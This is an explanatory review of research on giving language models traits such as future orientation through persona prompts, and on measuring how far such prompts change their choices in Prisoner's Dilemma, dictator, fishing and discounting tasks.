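# Prompting language models to adopt a trait, such as future-oriented thinking, and how far such personas change their decisions in games

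## What does it mean to give a model a trait, and why test it in a game?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text continues. Users often put a persona prompt before a task, which is text that gives the model a character, trait or role to adopt, such as a patient investor or someone who cares only about personal profit. A trait is a lasting disposition, such as patience or agreeableness, that should show in many different situations. It differs from a goal, such as finishing with the most points, and from a rule for one task, such as cooperating in the first round. Future orientation is a trait because a person who has it gives weight to later outcomes in many kinds of choices, including those about money, health or fishing.

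To test whether a few sentences in a prompt can give a language model a comparable trait, many researchers have had models play the games that economists use to study people.

### How a prompt shapes what a model writes

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ). Given the tokens so far (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software then draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A persona prompt comes early in the text, so the probabilities of all later tokens depend on it. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so without it the model behaves as it did before.

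The continuation tends to fit the description because the training data include novels, screenplays, biographies and interview transcripts, in which a character introduced as a miser usually goes on to act like one. A program that predicts such texts well has to reproduce this pattern.

Developers rarely release a model in this raw state. After pre-training, they adjust the model until it answers as a helpful assistant by default, a phase called post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training yields a predictor that can simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a persona prompt is still evidence about which character's words come next, even after post-training. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, but it explains why a model can take on a character that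 its developers never trained it to have.

There is direct evidence that models easily leave their default persona, the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and asked three models 240 questions under each prompt. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. But the models still kept some of the Assistant in roles close to its own work, such as lawyer or debugger, where they typically took on the job while still identifying themselves as language models.

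The persona usually goes in the system prompt. Microsoft's *System prompt engineering* defines this as a set of natural-language instructions that run behind the scenes and can govern a system's purpose, tone and personality. The system prompt normally comes before all the messages in the conversation, so the model processes each new message with those instructions in context.

That position does not make the persona permanent. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a performer in improvisational theatre, whose character is never fixed, and the conversation can extend or overwrite the opening description. This matters in games with many rounds. By round eight, the model's input includes seven rounds of moves and scores, and a record of betrayal may counteract a prompt that describes a trusting person.

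### Sounding, saying and choosing

Suppose that a prompt describes a patient person and the model's output changes. The change could be any of these:

- The model sounds different. Its sentences grow measured and mention the long run.
- The model says different things about itself. Asked whether it would wait for a larger reward, it answers yes, or it scores high on a psychologist's questionnaire about patience.
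- The model chooses differently. Offered 50 points now or 80 points later, it takes the 80 more often than it did without the prompt.

Much of the evidence that persona prompts work concerns only how a model sounds and describes itself, which doesn't show that the prompts change its decisions. Lu and colleagues, for instance, had a second model judge whether each answer expressed the role fully, partly or not at all. That is a sensible test of role-play, but it doesn't show what a model playing a miser would do with money. A survey of the field, *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), reports that models tend to break character in long dialogues, when the scenario changes and in simulated decisions, and that prompts about linguistic style are not enough to prevent this. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether a model that talks in character also plays games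 in character.

A model outputs "Option J" in a game in the same way as it outputs "I am a patient person". Both are only text, and the model never receives any points, which is a reason not to read human motives into the results. But "Option J", unlike the self-description, is also a move in the game. The experimenter's software computes a score from it and feeds the result into the next round, much as the software around an AI agent turns the model's text into a purchase or a deleted file.

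The difference matters for the oversight of AI systems because a prompt is the easiest way to shape what an agent does, taking minutes to write and requiring no training. Developers have reason to expect it to work. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that when giving the model a role, "even a single sentence makes a difference", and OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command that includes developers' instructions. A company that describes its purchasing agent as prudent and far-sighted is relying on the prompt to change the model's choices, as is a social scientist who uses prompted models as stand-ins for people. If only the tone has changed, the company will read explanations that sound prudent even when the purchases are not.

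### The games

Games are a good way to test the claim about choices because each move is one of a few known options, which the experimenter can count without having to interpret the model's writing. The payoffs are known too, so the experimenter can work out what a purely self-interested player would do. Economists and psychologists have also run the same games with people for decades.

The most common is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. In the standard version the points are as follows, with player A's score first:

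| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better to defect either way, and the same holds for B. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. A player who alone switches to cooperation drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could go from 3 points to 5 by defecting. Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 points each, to mutual defection, which gives them 1. A game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse than if everyone had cooperated when everyone acts that way, is a social dilemma.

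Repeating the game changes the reasoning because patience now matters. Suppose that the game has no fixed end and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Let δ be the discount factor, the value now of one point received one round later. Cooperating throughout is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once gets 5 points and then 1 point in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperation does at least as well when δ is ½ or more, so a patient player has a selfish reason to cooperate that an impatient player lacks.

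In a one-shot game, patience gives a player no reason to cooperate, because there are no later rewards. If a prompt about patience still raises cooperation, the cause must be something else, perhaps an association in the training text between being patient and being nice. Patience also gives no reason to cooperate when players know which round is last, at least if they are perfectly rational. Defection is best in the last round, so it is also best in the round before, and so on back to the first.

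The dictator game is simpler. One player receives a sum, such as 100 points, and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. A player who cares only about points gives nothing, though many people give something. Because the recipient cannot retaliate, the game separates generosity from strategy. Phelps and Russell (2025) tested GPT-3.5 with this game and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

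A common-pool resource is a shared stock, such as fish or apples, that regrows unless the players over-harvest it. Suppose four players share a lake of 80 fish, and the fish left after each round double, up to a limit of 80. If each player takes 10 fish, 40 remain and the lake refills. If one player takes 20 instead, only 30 remain, and they grow back to 60. The lake can then sustain a catch of only 7.5 fish per player each round, down from 10. The greedy player gains 10 extra fish once, but all four players are limited to the smaller catch until they hold back enough for the lake to refill. Each player must therefore weigh an immediate gain against the group's interest and their own later catches, which makes the game a natural test for a future-oriented persona.

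### Baselines, rates and temperature

The usual measure in a Prisoner's Dilemma is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player cooperates. To measure a persona's effect, researchers need to compare this rate with the same model's rate in the same game without the persona prompt. A model that cooperates 20% of the time with a selfish persona might cooperate 90% of the time without it, or it might still cooperate 20% of the time, in which case the prompt had no effect on the rate.

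A setting called temperature complicates the comparison. It controls how much chance enters when the software draws the next token. As Real Python, a site for programmers, explains, the software divides the model's raw score for each candidate token by the temperature T before it converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If "cooperate" has a raw score one unit above "defect" and these are the only options, the model cooperates 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and nearly 100% as the temperature approaches 0. Low temperatures can therefore hide a large change in probability or exaggerate a small one. At temperature 0, a persona that lowered the underlying probability of cooperating from 73% to 55% would have no visible effect, while one that lowered it from 51% to 49% would switch the model from always cooperating to always defecting.

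Anthropic warns in its reference for programmers that even a temperature of 0 does not make the output fully deterministic. For models released after Claude Opus 4.6, its interface rejects any temperature other than 1. Experimenters who use those models therefore have to play each game many times and report the average.

### What models do without a persona

*Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), is the best-known study of unprompted play. They gave five models the rules of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in plain text, added the results so far before each round, and asked for a one-token answer at temperature 0. They labelled the options J and F so that words such as "cooperate" would not influence the choice. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, that player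 got 10 and the other got 0. These payoffs differ from the standard ones but preserve the dilemma.

The models cooperated at very different rates. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 cooperated in every round against every opponent, including a scripted one that always defected. Claude 2 cooperated in only 10% to 20% of rounds. GPT-4 began by cooperating and continued for as long as the other player did, so two copies of GPT-4 cooperated throughout. But after the other player defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Against a scripted player that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 scored 90 points and its opponent 10. If GPT-4 had cooperated again from round two on, it would have scored 72 and its opponent 82. Refusing to cooperate therefore raised GPT-4's own score by 18 points but reduced the joint total from 154 to 100.

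Akata and colleagues checked whether the result came from their wording. They reordered and relabelled the options, changed points to dollars or coins, and tried two cover stories. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in all but two of these versions, both of which used coins. It did cooperate again when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, an idea the researchers took from experiments on human forgiveness. That information changed GPT-4's decisions without giving it a trait. A persona experiment therefore ideally needs a second comparison besides the baseline, with added text of similar length that describes no character, to show that the trait caused any change in decisions.

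GPT-4 also played as if the future did not matter. It played the last round like any other, and it did not change its play when the researchers varied the chance that the game would continue. People, by contrast, often cooperate more when they are likely to meet the other player again. A future-oriented prompt could therefore have changed GPT-4's play a lot, if such prompts affect choices at all.

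These models are now old. The journal received the paper in December 2023, and Anthropic's current prompting guide no longer covers Claude 2. The method is dated too, because the five models had to answer in a single token, with no room to reason, whereas several of Anthropic's newest models have a thinking mode that users cannot switch off. Later work also suggests that unprompted play can be more human-like. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduced the cooperation patterns of human populations without any persona prompts.

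## How is a trait written into a prompt?

The simplest persona prompt names the trait. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told twelve models "you need to be future-oriented" and then had them choose between smaller sums soon and larger sums later, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. A matching prompt replaced "future-oriented" with "present-oriented".

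This wording leaves the model to infer almost everything, including how far ahead to look, how much to give up now and whose future counts. A person saving for a pension and a politician planning the next campaign are both future-oriented. An advantage of the short wording is that it doesn't mention money or weeks, so any effect on the choice has to come from the meaning of "future-oriented". Other techniques give more detail, and some leave the model little to decide.

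### Graded adjectives

Adjectives suit the Big Five well because psychologists identified these five traits by analysing which adjectives people apply to one another. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) therefore built prompts from 104 adjectives in opposed pairs, such as silent and talkative, and assigned each pair to one of the five traits. Qualifiers set the strength on a nine-level scale, from "extremely silent" through "neither silent nor talkative" to "extremely talkative". At level seven of extraversion, the character is "extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous". At level four, it is "a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent", and so on.

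To check the method, the prompted models were given a 300-item personality questionnaire. In eleven of twelve models, the scores followed the prompted levels closely, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.8 (1 means the orderings match perfectly). The size of the shift varied much more. On a scale from 1 to 5, going from the lowest prompted level to the highest moved the typical score by 3.67 points in Flan-PaLM 540B, but by only 0.78 points in the far smaller Mistral 7B Instruct. Setting all five traits at once was harder for every model. The prompts also changed how models wrote. When the largest model of each family wrote social media posts in character, software rated the personality shown in the posts, and its ratings correlated with the prompted levels at 0.68 to 0.82 on average.

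Neither test involved a choice with payoffs. The questionnaire result may also be partly circular, because one of the test statements is "I value cooperation over competition" and "cooperative" is one of the adjectives for agreeableness. A model could therefore score high just by matching related words. *FATE-5* (2026), a later method for setting Big Five levels, warns that widely available questionnaire items may also be in the models' training data. It therefore trains on one set of questionnaires, evaluates on another, and also tests the models in dialogue.

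The overlap in vocabulary matters even more in games. The adjectives for agreeableness include "cooperative", "generous", "altruistic" and "unselfish". If a prompt describes someone as extremely uncooperative and the game offers a choice between cooperating and defecting, choosing to defect requires hardly any inference.

Future orientation, however, has no obvious place in the list. "Patient" appears, but as the opposite of "irritable", so it means slow to anger. The nearest words are "thrifty" and "self-disciplined", which belong to conscientiousness, and "impulsive", which belongs to neuroticism. Anyone writing a far-sighted persona from this list has to mix traits or add new adjectives.

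Later researchers have reused the list and varied the format. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) pairs the same adjectives with short self-report statements, to confirm that each prompt has shifted the intended trait. *SAC* (2025) extends graded intensity from five traits to sixteen. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) replaces the qualifiers with measured values, and its sample prompt gives a character's risk aversion as −0.6871043035159886. A number is more exact than "very", but sixteen decimal places probably don't help a model decide how to divide coins.

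### Roles and life stories

A social role implies many traits in a few words. Another of Mazyaki and colleagues' prompts was "you are a finance minister", which doesn't mention time. The model has to infer that ministers plan budgets years ahead, though it could just as well infer that they worry about the next election. A role also brings in qualities the experimenter may not want. If the model, playing the minister, waits for the larger sum, the reason could be patience or a sense of duty towards public money.

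A biography gives the model a particular person to play. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 characters, each with a name, an age and a background, for a repeated game with the payoffs of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, where splitting is cooperation and stealing is defection. Sofia Mendes, 19, comes from a small village, is shy and avoids conflict, so the model has to work out what she would do when a partner steals. Miguel Lopes, 22, "refuses to exploit anyone, even at personal cost", which almost rules out stealing from a partner who splits. Hugo Campos, 27, retaliates if betrayed, which is close to a complete plan for the game.

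Life stories also mix traits. One character, 23-year-old Marta Coelho, trains to win and always wants to be ahead. Leon and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 rate the characters on the Big Five. It rated Marta high in conscientiousness and low in agreeableness, which put her in the "principled" group with a woman who cares most about keeping her word. If Marta steals, the group's average becomes a poor measure of how principled characters behave.

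Serapio-García and colleagues used biographies to vary their prompts deliberately. They put one of 50 everyday self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes", before the trait adjectives. Each trait level then had 50 different characters, so no result depended on the details of one biography.

### From the CFC Scale to the CFC prompts

Psychological questionnaires contain ready-made descriptions of a trait, and a researcher can turn them into a prompt by changing "I" to "you". *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) uses similar lines for a dictator game, such as "You are honest in your interactions". They come from trait descriptions in HEXACO, a six-trait personality model related to the Big Five.

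The standard questionnaire for future orientation is the Consideration of Future Consequences (CFC) Scale, which Strathman, Gleicher, Boninger and Edwards published in 1994. Medical Data Models, an online collection of research forms, reproduces its 12 statements. People rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (extremely uncharacteristic) to 5 (extremely characteristic). Five statements describe concern for distant outcomes and seven describe concern for immediate ones. The scorer replaces each answer r to the seven short-term statements with 6 − r, then adds up all 12 numbers. The total runs from 12 to 60, and a higher total means more consideration of the future.

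Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, split the scale in two. Under the heading "Your trait", their CFC-Long prompt lists the five long-term statements in the second person. Lightly reworded, they are:

- You consider how things might be in the future and try to influence them by what you do each day.
- You often do things whose results may take many years to appear.
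- You would give up some happiness or comfort now for the sake of later results.
- You take warnings about negative outcomes seriously, even when the outcome is many years away.
- You put behaviour with important distant consequences above behaviour with less important immediate ones.

The CFC-Short prompt lists the other seven:

- You act only to satisfy immediate concerns and figure that the future will take care of itself.
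- Only the immediate outcomes of your actions, within days or weeks, influence your behaviour.
- Your convenience is a big factor in what you decide and do.
- You generally ignore warnings about future problems, because you expect a solution before they reach crisis level.
- You think that sacrificing now is usually unnecessary, since you can deal with future outcomes later.
- You act only to satisfy immediate concerns and figure that you will handle any later problems when they come.
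- Your day-to-day work matters more to you than behaviour with distant outcomes, because its outcomes are specific.

None of these statements mentions sharing or other people. That makes them better suited to a social dilemma than the adjectives for agreeableness, since a model that holds back after reading them must have connected restraint with the future without the prompt making that link. However, the statements refer to days, weeks and years, so the model has to interpret "many years" in a game of 50 steps.

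CFC-Short is also a stronger prompt than CFC-Long when scored on the scale. Someone who agrees completely with the five long-term statements and answers "uncertain" to the other seven scores 5 × 5 + 7 × 3 = 46. Someone who agrees completely with the seven short-term statements and answers "uncertain" to the other five scores 7 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 22. The midpoint of the scale is 36, so CFC-Long is 10 points above it and CFC-Short is 14 points below.

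Psychologists have since questioned whether the scale measures a single trait. Joireman and colleagues separated concern with future consequences from concern with immediate ones and developed a 14-item version with a score for each, according to *A German Validation of Four Questionnaires*. A person can care a great deal about both, so the CFC-Long prompt doesn't rule out a taste for quick rewards. A difference in results between the two prompts could also come entirely from one of them, and only a comparison with the baseline can show which.

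### Joining the trait to a goal

The trait is one part of a longer instruction, which Nguyen and colleagues write as

Ψ = Ψₘ ⊕ Ψᵣ ⊕ Ψ_CFC

where ⊕ joins texts end to end. The parts are:

- Ψₘ, the motivation: "You are motivated by earning as much reward as possible."
- Ψᵣ, the basic rationale. This is practical guidance meant to prevent invalid moves, to help the model reason over a long history, and to prevent uncoordinated moves that could do irreversible damage.
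- Ψ_CFC, the trait, which consists of the five long-term or the seven short-term statements.

The model also receives the rules, the current state of the game, its latest reward and a record of recent steps. The prompt ends with the beginning of an answer, "Based on my trait and motivation, my decision is", for the model to complete.

The motivation and the trait are compatible because "as much reward as possible" doesn't specify a period, and the trait describes how to weigh rewards that come at different times. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison agent has the same motivation and rationale but no trait, so it is a baseline for measuring the effect of the trait alone. It can't show what the models would do without a stated goal.

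The rationale's guidance against irreversible damage already favours restraint. In the apple-harvesting game, this guidance raised the group's rewards far more when combined with CFC-Long than without a trait, so some of the apparent far-sightedness may depend on it.

Goals can have large effects by themselves. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tested persona instructions in the board game Ludo and found that most had weak effects, with scores for how well the moves matched the persona mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. The greedy persona worked best overall, probably because it included a concrete aim, to advance toward home, while "be aggressive" describes only a style. But one model followed the aggressive persona very closely, scoring 0.93. When another model, Haiku, could either capture a piece or play safe, it captured 66% of the time with a neutral prompt but 88% when told to play safely.

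Stating a goal in the prompt can also make a model behave less like the people it stands in for. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents* cites a study in which Kitadai and colleagues had models play the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The results were closer to those of human experiments when the prompt did not explicitly tell the models to maximise profit. Experimenters often add such an instruction to clarify the rules, without thinking of it as part of the persona.

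### Choosing prompts by how well they match people

In all of these techniques, someone writes a description and hopes the model draws the right conclusions from it. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, use data on human play to choose between descriptions. They illustrate the difficulty of choosing with a made-up dictator game in which people with $20 to divide offer between $6 and $9. The prompt "you randomly offer between $6 and $9" could reproduce those offers perfectly, but it makes no sense if the player has only $5. "You are self-interested but fair" might fit the $20 game equally well and still apply to the smaller sum. No amount of data from the $20 game alone can separate the two prompts.

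Their remedy is to draw up candidate prompts from a theory of behaviour, fit them to one game, and then test them on a different one. For the fitting, they run the model with each candidate θ, which gives a distribution of choices P_θ. They then look for the weights w_θ that bring the mixture closest to the human distribution P:

minimise d(P, Σ w_θ P_θ), where every w_θ ≥ 0 and the weights add up to 1

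Here d measures the distance between two distributions. A second method tunes numbers within a single prompt, such as the weight a player puts on their own payoff.

They tried the first method on a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. Asking for 20 is the safe choice, but 19 beats 20, 18 beats 19, and so on, so each request suggests how many steps ahead the player has thought. Most people asked for 17 or 18. Without a persona, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 runs.

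Manning and Horton wrote ten candidate prompts, most of them about steps of reasoning. Fitting put 47% of the weight on "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker" and 34% on a prompt that ranged from zero steps to five. On their distance measure, where 0 is a perfect match, the weighted mixture reduced the gap between GPT-4o and people from 2.7 to 0.3. In two variants of the game with different payoffs, not used for fitting, the gap fell from 0.93 to 0.15 and from 0.95 to 0.28.

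They also fitted prompts with no theory behind them. Fitting a set of famous names put 89% of the weight on Julius Caesar, and the set still matched people poorly. Ten prompts of the form "You always pick N" matched the original game perfectly, with a distance of 0, but did worse than plain GPT-4o on both variants.

So a perfect fit in one game is no evidence that a prompt describes a disposition. The prompts about reasoning did much better when the game changed. On 1,500 games drawn at random from 883,320 new ones, GPT-4o assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices with these prompts as without them. A researcher could apply the same procedure to patience, for example by fitting prompts to people's saving decisions and testing them on a fishing game.

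### Four prompts for one lake

In the lake from the previous section, the remaining fish double each round, so the four players can keep taking 40 of the 80. Here are four ways to write a future-oriented fisher for this game:

| Form | Prompt | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | "You need to be future-oriented." | How far ahead to look, whether that means fishing less, and how many fish to take |
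| Graded adjectives | "You are very patient, very thrifty and very far-sighted." | What these qualities imply for fishing, and how many fish to take |
| Biography | "You are Marit, 58. Overfishing emptied the bay where you grew up, and you have never forgiven it." | How many fish to take |
| Stated goal | "Your goal is to leave half the fish in the lake every round." | How to divide 40 fish among four players |

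The bare instruction and the adjectives describe a disposition, so they would make just as much sense before a question on another topic, such as pensions. The biography indicates the direction of the answer, and the goal nearly specifies the number.

The same forms could also convey the trait without dictating the move. If Marit had instead started saving for a pension with her first pay and planted an orchard at 30, the biography would show a far-sighted person without mentioning fish. A prompt in any of these forms can dictate the move, and it does so more the more its content overlaps with the game's.

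The difference shows if the remaining fish grow more slowly, by only a quarter each round. To get back to 80, the players then have to leave 64, which allows a catch of 16, or 4 each. A model that has taken on a patient disposition should fish less in response. A model that follows the prompt's stated goal exactly will leave 40, which grow to 50, then leave 25, which grow to about 31, and will gradually empty the lake.

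When Marit takes few fish from the original lake, the model may only be responding to a strong hint in the prompt. Psychologists have long worried about this with human subjects. Orne's classic paper *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962) opens with a remark from 1908 that an experimenter's questions "suggest the shade of reply expected". Zizzo's *Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments* defines demand effects as changes in behaviour caused by cues about what behaviour is appropriate. These effects can be social, as when people want to please the experimenter, or purely cognitive. The cognitive kind is enough to affect a language model, because a story about a ruined bay makes a small catch a more likely continuation.

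Zizzo argues that demand effects are usually a problem only when the cues point the same way as the experimenter's prediction. In persona experiments they nearly always do, since the prompt and the prediction come from the same idea. This is a problem for anyone who wants to claim that the model has adopted a trait, or who needs the agent to act sensibly in situations that the prompt's author didn't foresee. A company that only wants its agent to leave fish in one particular lake can ignore it, because the prompt is supposed to influence the model, and the company may as well state how many fish to leave.

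Models respond to such cues. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on language models and found that some of the well-known effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment.

Experimenters usually hide the purpose of an experiment from human subjects, but doing the same with a language model can distort the results. A human subject has an age, an income and a history whatever the experimenter reveals. Gui and Toubia (2023) point out in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that a simulated subject is defined only by the prompt, so changing one detail can change others that the prompt leaves open. "Future-oriented" might also suggest someone older or richer, and either could affect the catch. Specifying these details in the prompt fixes them but risks revealing the purpose of the experiment.

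A partial check is to remove the explicit behavioural advice and see whether the effect remains. To make models more or less agreeable in debates, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, used prompts that combined a trait level with instructions on how to behave. They then repeated part of the experiment with the trait level alone. They still call their prompts "behavioral configurations" and do not claim to have tested stable, human-like traits.

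### Traits, goals, strategies and facts

A prompt can raise cooperation without changing how patient the model is. We can make this precise with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma worked out earlier, in which cooperation is worthwhile when the discount factor δ is at least ½.

A trait prompt about the future should work by raising δ, whereas a prompt that sets a goal changes which payoffs count. If the prompt tells the model to maximise the two players' combined points, mutual cooperation is worth 6, a single defection 5 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does, even for a player who gives future payoffs no weight.

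A strategy, such as "cooperate until the other player defects", specifies the moves directly and makes δ irrelevant. Hugo's habit of retaliating is also a strategy, though the prompt presents it as part of his life story.

Facts about the game's length are the easiest to confuse with patience. If the game continues after each round with probability p, a player with discount factor δ values a point in the next round at pδ now, and should cooperate when pδ is at least ½. A patient player with δ = 0.9 should cooperate if p is 0.9, because pδ is 0.81. If p is 0.5, pδ is 0.45 and the same player should defect, despite being just as patient.

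One of Mazyaki and colleagues' prompts has this ambiguity because it asks the model to imagine a national disaster in which resources are scarce and the future is uncertain. A model that then takes the money now may be acting as a patient person would in an emergency. The prompt also tells the model to forget that it is an AI and act as a human being, so the fair comparison is with the prompt that has only that instruction.

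A one-shot game helps separate a patient trait from a cooperative goal. With no later rounds, patience gives no reason to cooperate, but the goal of maximising combined points still does.

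## Does telling a model to think ahead make it value later rewards more?

A few models clearly give later rewards more weight (a higher discount factor) when told to think ahead, at least when they choose between two sums of money. It is harder to show that the same instruction raises the discount factor in a repeated game, because cooperation can also rise for reasons unrelated to the future.

### Inferring a discount factor from a list of choices

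A discount factor can describe any reward and any delay. Someone who finds $90 today as good as $100 in a year has a yearly discount factor of 0.9. Few people could state their own, so economists infer it from a list of choices. The later payment stays the same down the list while the sooner one shrinks, and the economist looks for the choice where the person starts to prefer waiting.

Mazyaki and colleagues used eight questions, each offering a choice between a sooner payment and 20 cents in four weeks. The sooner payment falls from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the last. Their paper describes the task as a choice such as 19 cents now against 20 cents in four weeks, but the questions themselves offer the sooner payment after one week, so the extra wait is three weeks.

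Suppose that a model takes the sooner payment in question 1 but waits from question 2 on, where the sooner payment is 19 cents. If δ is the discount factor for the three-week wait, the later 20 cents are worth 20δ cents, and the two answers imply

19 ≤ 20δ ≤ 20, so 0.95 ≤ δ ≤ 1

A model that doesn't switch until question 8 takes the sooner sum when it is 14 cents but waits when it is 13 cents, so its δ lies between 0.65 and 0.70. Mazyaki and colleagues' scale runs from 0.62 to 0.95.

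Even the top score on this scale implies great impatience if the same discounting continues for a year. At a discount factor of 0.95 every three weeks, $100 in a year is worth $41 today, and at 0.62 it is worth less than 3 cents. A saver content with 5% interest a year would switch at question 2, and so would someone far less patient. The list can separate very impatient choosers from one another, but it gives everyone else the top score. If a model already gets that score without a persona prompt, the list can't show whether a future-oriented persona makes it more patient.

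### Twelve models and one sentence

To measure how far prompts could shift a model's patience, Mazyaki and colleagues subtracted its average discount factor under the present-oriented prompt from its average under the future-oriented one. The largest possible gap was 0.95 − 0.62 = 0.33. Because this measure leaves out the baseline, a large gap could come mostly from the present-oriented prompt.

Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came near 0.33. The other ten models, from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Google and Alibaba, fell well short, and GPT-4o discounted the later payment more heavily when told to be future-oriented. Mazyaki and colleagues think it misunderstood the instruction. But they also report that GPT-4o's answers to the same question varied so much that they resembled random numbers, so the shift may be partly noise. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, whatever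 the prompt.

The two responsive models also leaned towards the later payment when told to act as finance ministers, and towards the sooner one in the national disaster scenario. They chose patiently when told to act as an AI. None of the twelve models changed its choices according to whether the prompt placed it in Iran, the USA or Europe.

DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini both generate reasoning before they answer, which may explain why they stood out. Models had to reply with the number of the question and "NOTHING ELSE", so a model without a separate reasoning stage had to apply "future-oriented" without writing out any reasoning first. One prompt included an instruction to think step by step without showing the steps, but a model that reasons only in its visible output can't really follow it.

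When asked why it had switched at question 7, a DeepSeek model answered that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated where a typical person would switch. In another run, it had switched at question 5. Models can't reliably report how they produced an answer, but if this explanation is right, the baseline score reflects the model's estimate of what a typical person would choose, and the future-oriented prompt changes the kind of person whose choice it estimates.

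The stakes were also tiny. No question offered more than 7 cents for waiting, and the money was imaginary. People discount small sums more steeply than large ones, so a model that imitates people could look impatient here but be more patient with larger sums. The models are old by now, too, as the version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024.

### Newer models

More recent tests use larger sums and include much stronger models. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. When the prompt set no deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later sum 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 88% of the time. A future-oriented prompt could therefore make these models only slightly more patient on this task. GPT-5.4's choices also depended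 on the amount. It chose the later sum 62.5% of the time when that sum was $100,000, and every time when it was $300,000 or $500,000.

Other models appeared to have a moderate preference only because their choices were averaged across both orders of the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later sum 55% of the time overall, but 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% when it was listed first. An experimenter who used only one order would have concluded that the model was either very patient or very impatient, and would have misjudged how much a persona prompt could change its choices.

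Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried eight framings, including one that emphasised long-term thinking, the closest match here to a future-oriented prompt. The models differed most from one another on this framing and one other. Across all eight, some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others barely moved. So newer models don't respond uniformly to such wording either.

The same researchers tested the persona of a heroin user, which can be compared with human data. They used a 27-item questionnaire to estimate a discount rate k, where a sum A paid in D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today, so a higher k means less patience. In the human data, k was 0.013 for ordinary adults and 0.025 for heroin users, so $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 to the first group and $57 to the second. When Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B answered directly, the persona multiplied k by about 1.6 in both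 models, but k stayed far below the human values.

When Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked the two models to think step by step, the models mostly made opposite choices under the heroin persona. The researchers raised the later sum to as much as 20 times the immediate one, looking for the amount that would change the answer. On 24 of 27 questions, no amount they tried stopped the 4B model from taking the money now. The 8B model chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions. Its reasoning described a patient in recovery who was practising self-control, and in one case it chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once. The prompt can plausibly describe either a character who takes the money now or one who waits, whereas "future-oriented" states the direction outright.

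Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, used prompts to give models emotions and found that reasoning played a similar role. On many tasks, the prompts had little effect on decisions unless the model reasoned first. When it did, the effects were often extreme. For example, a model prompted to feel mild fear never gambled. Similarly, in Mazyaki and colleagues' study, a single adjective moved two reasoning models across almost the whole scale. Few people would change that much after being told to think ahead, so a large effect may exaggerate patience rather than show how a patient person would decide.

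Even with reasoning switched on, a model may make choices that no discount factor below 1 can describe. Tak and colleagues estimated how the chance of choosing the later payment depends on the length of the wait and the size of the premium. Qwen3-4B with reasoning required a smaller premium for a longer wait, as if waiting were itself attractive. The 8B model showed the normal pattern, requiring a larger premium for a longer wait.

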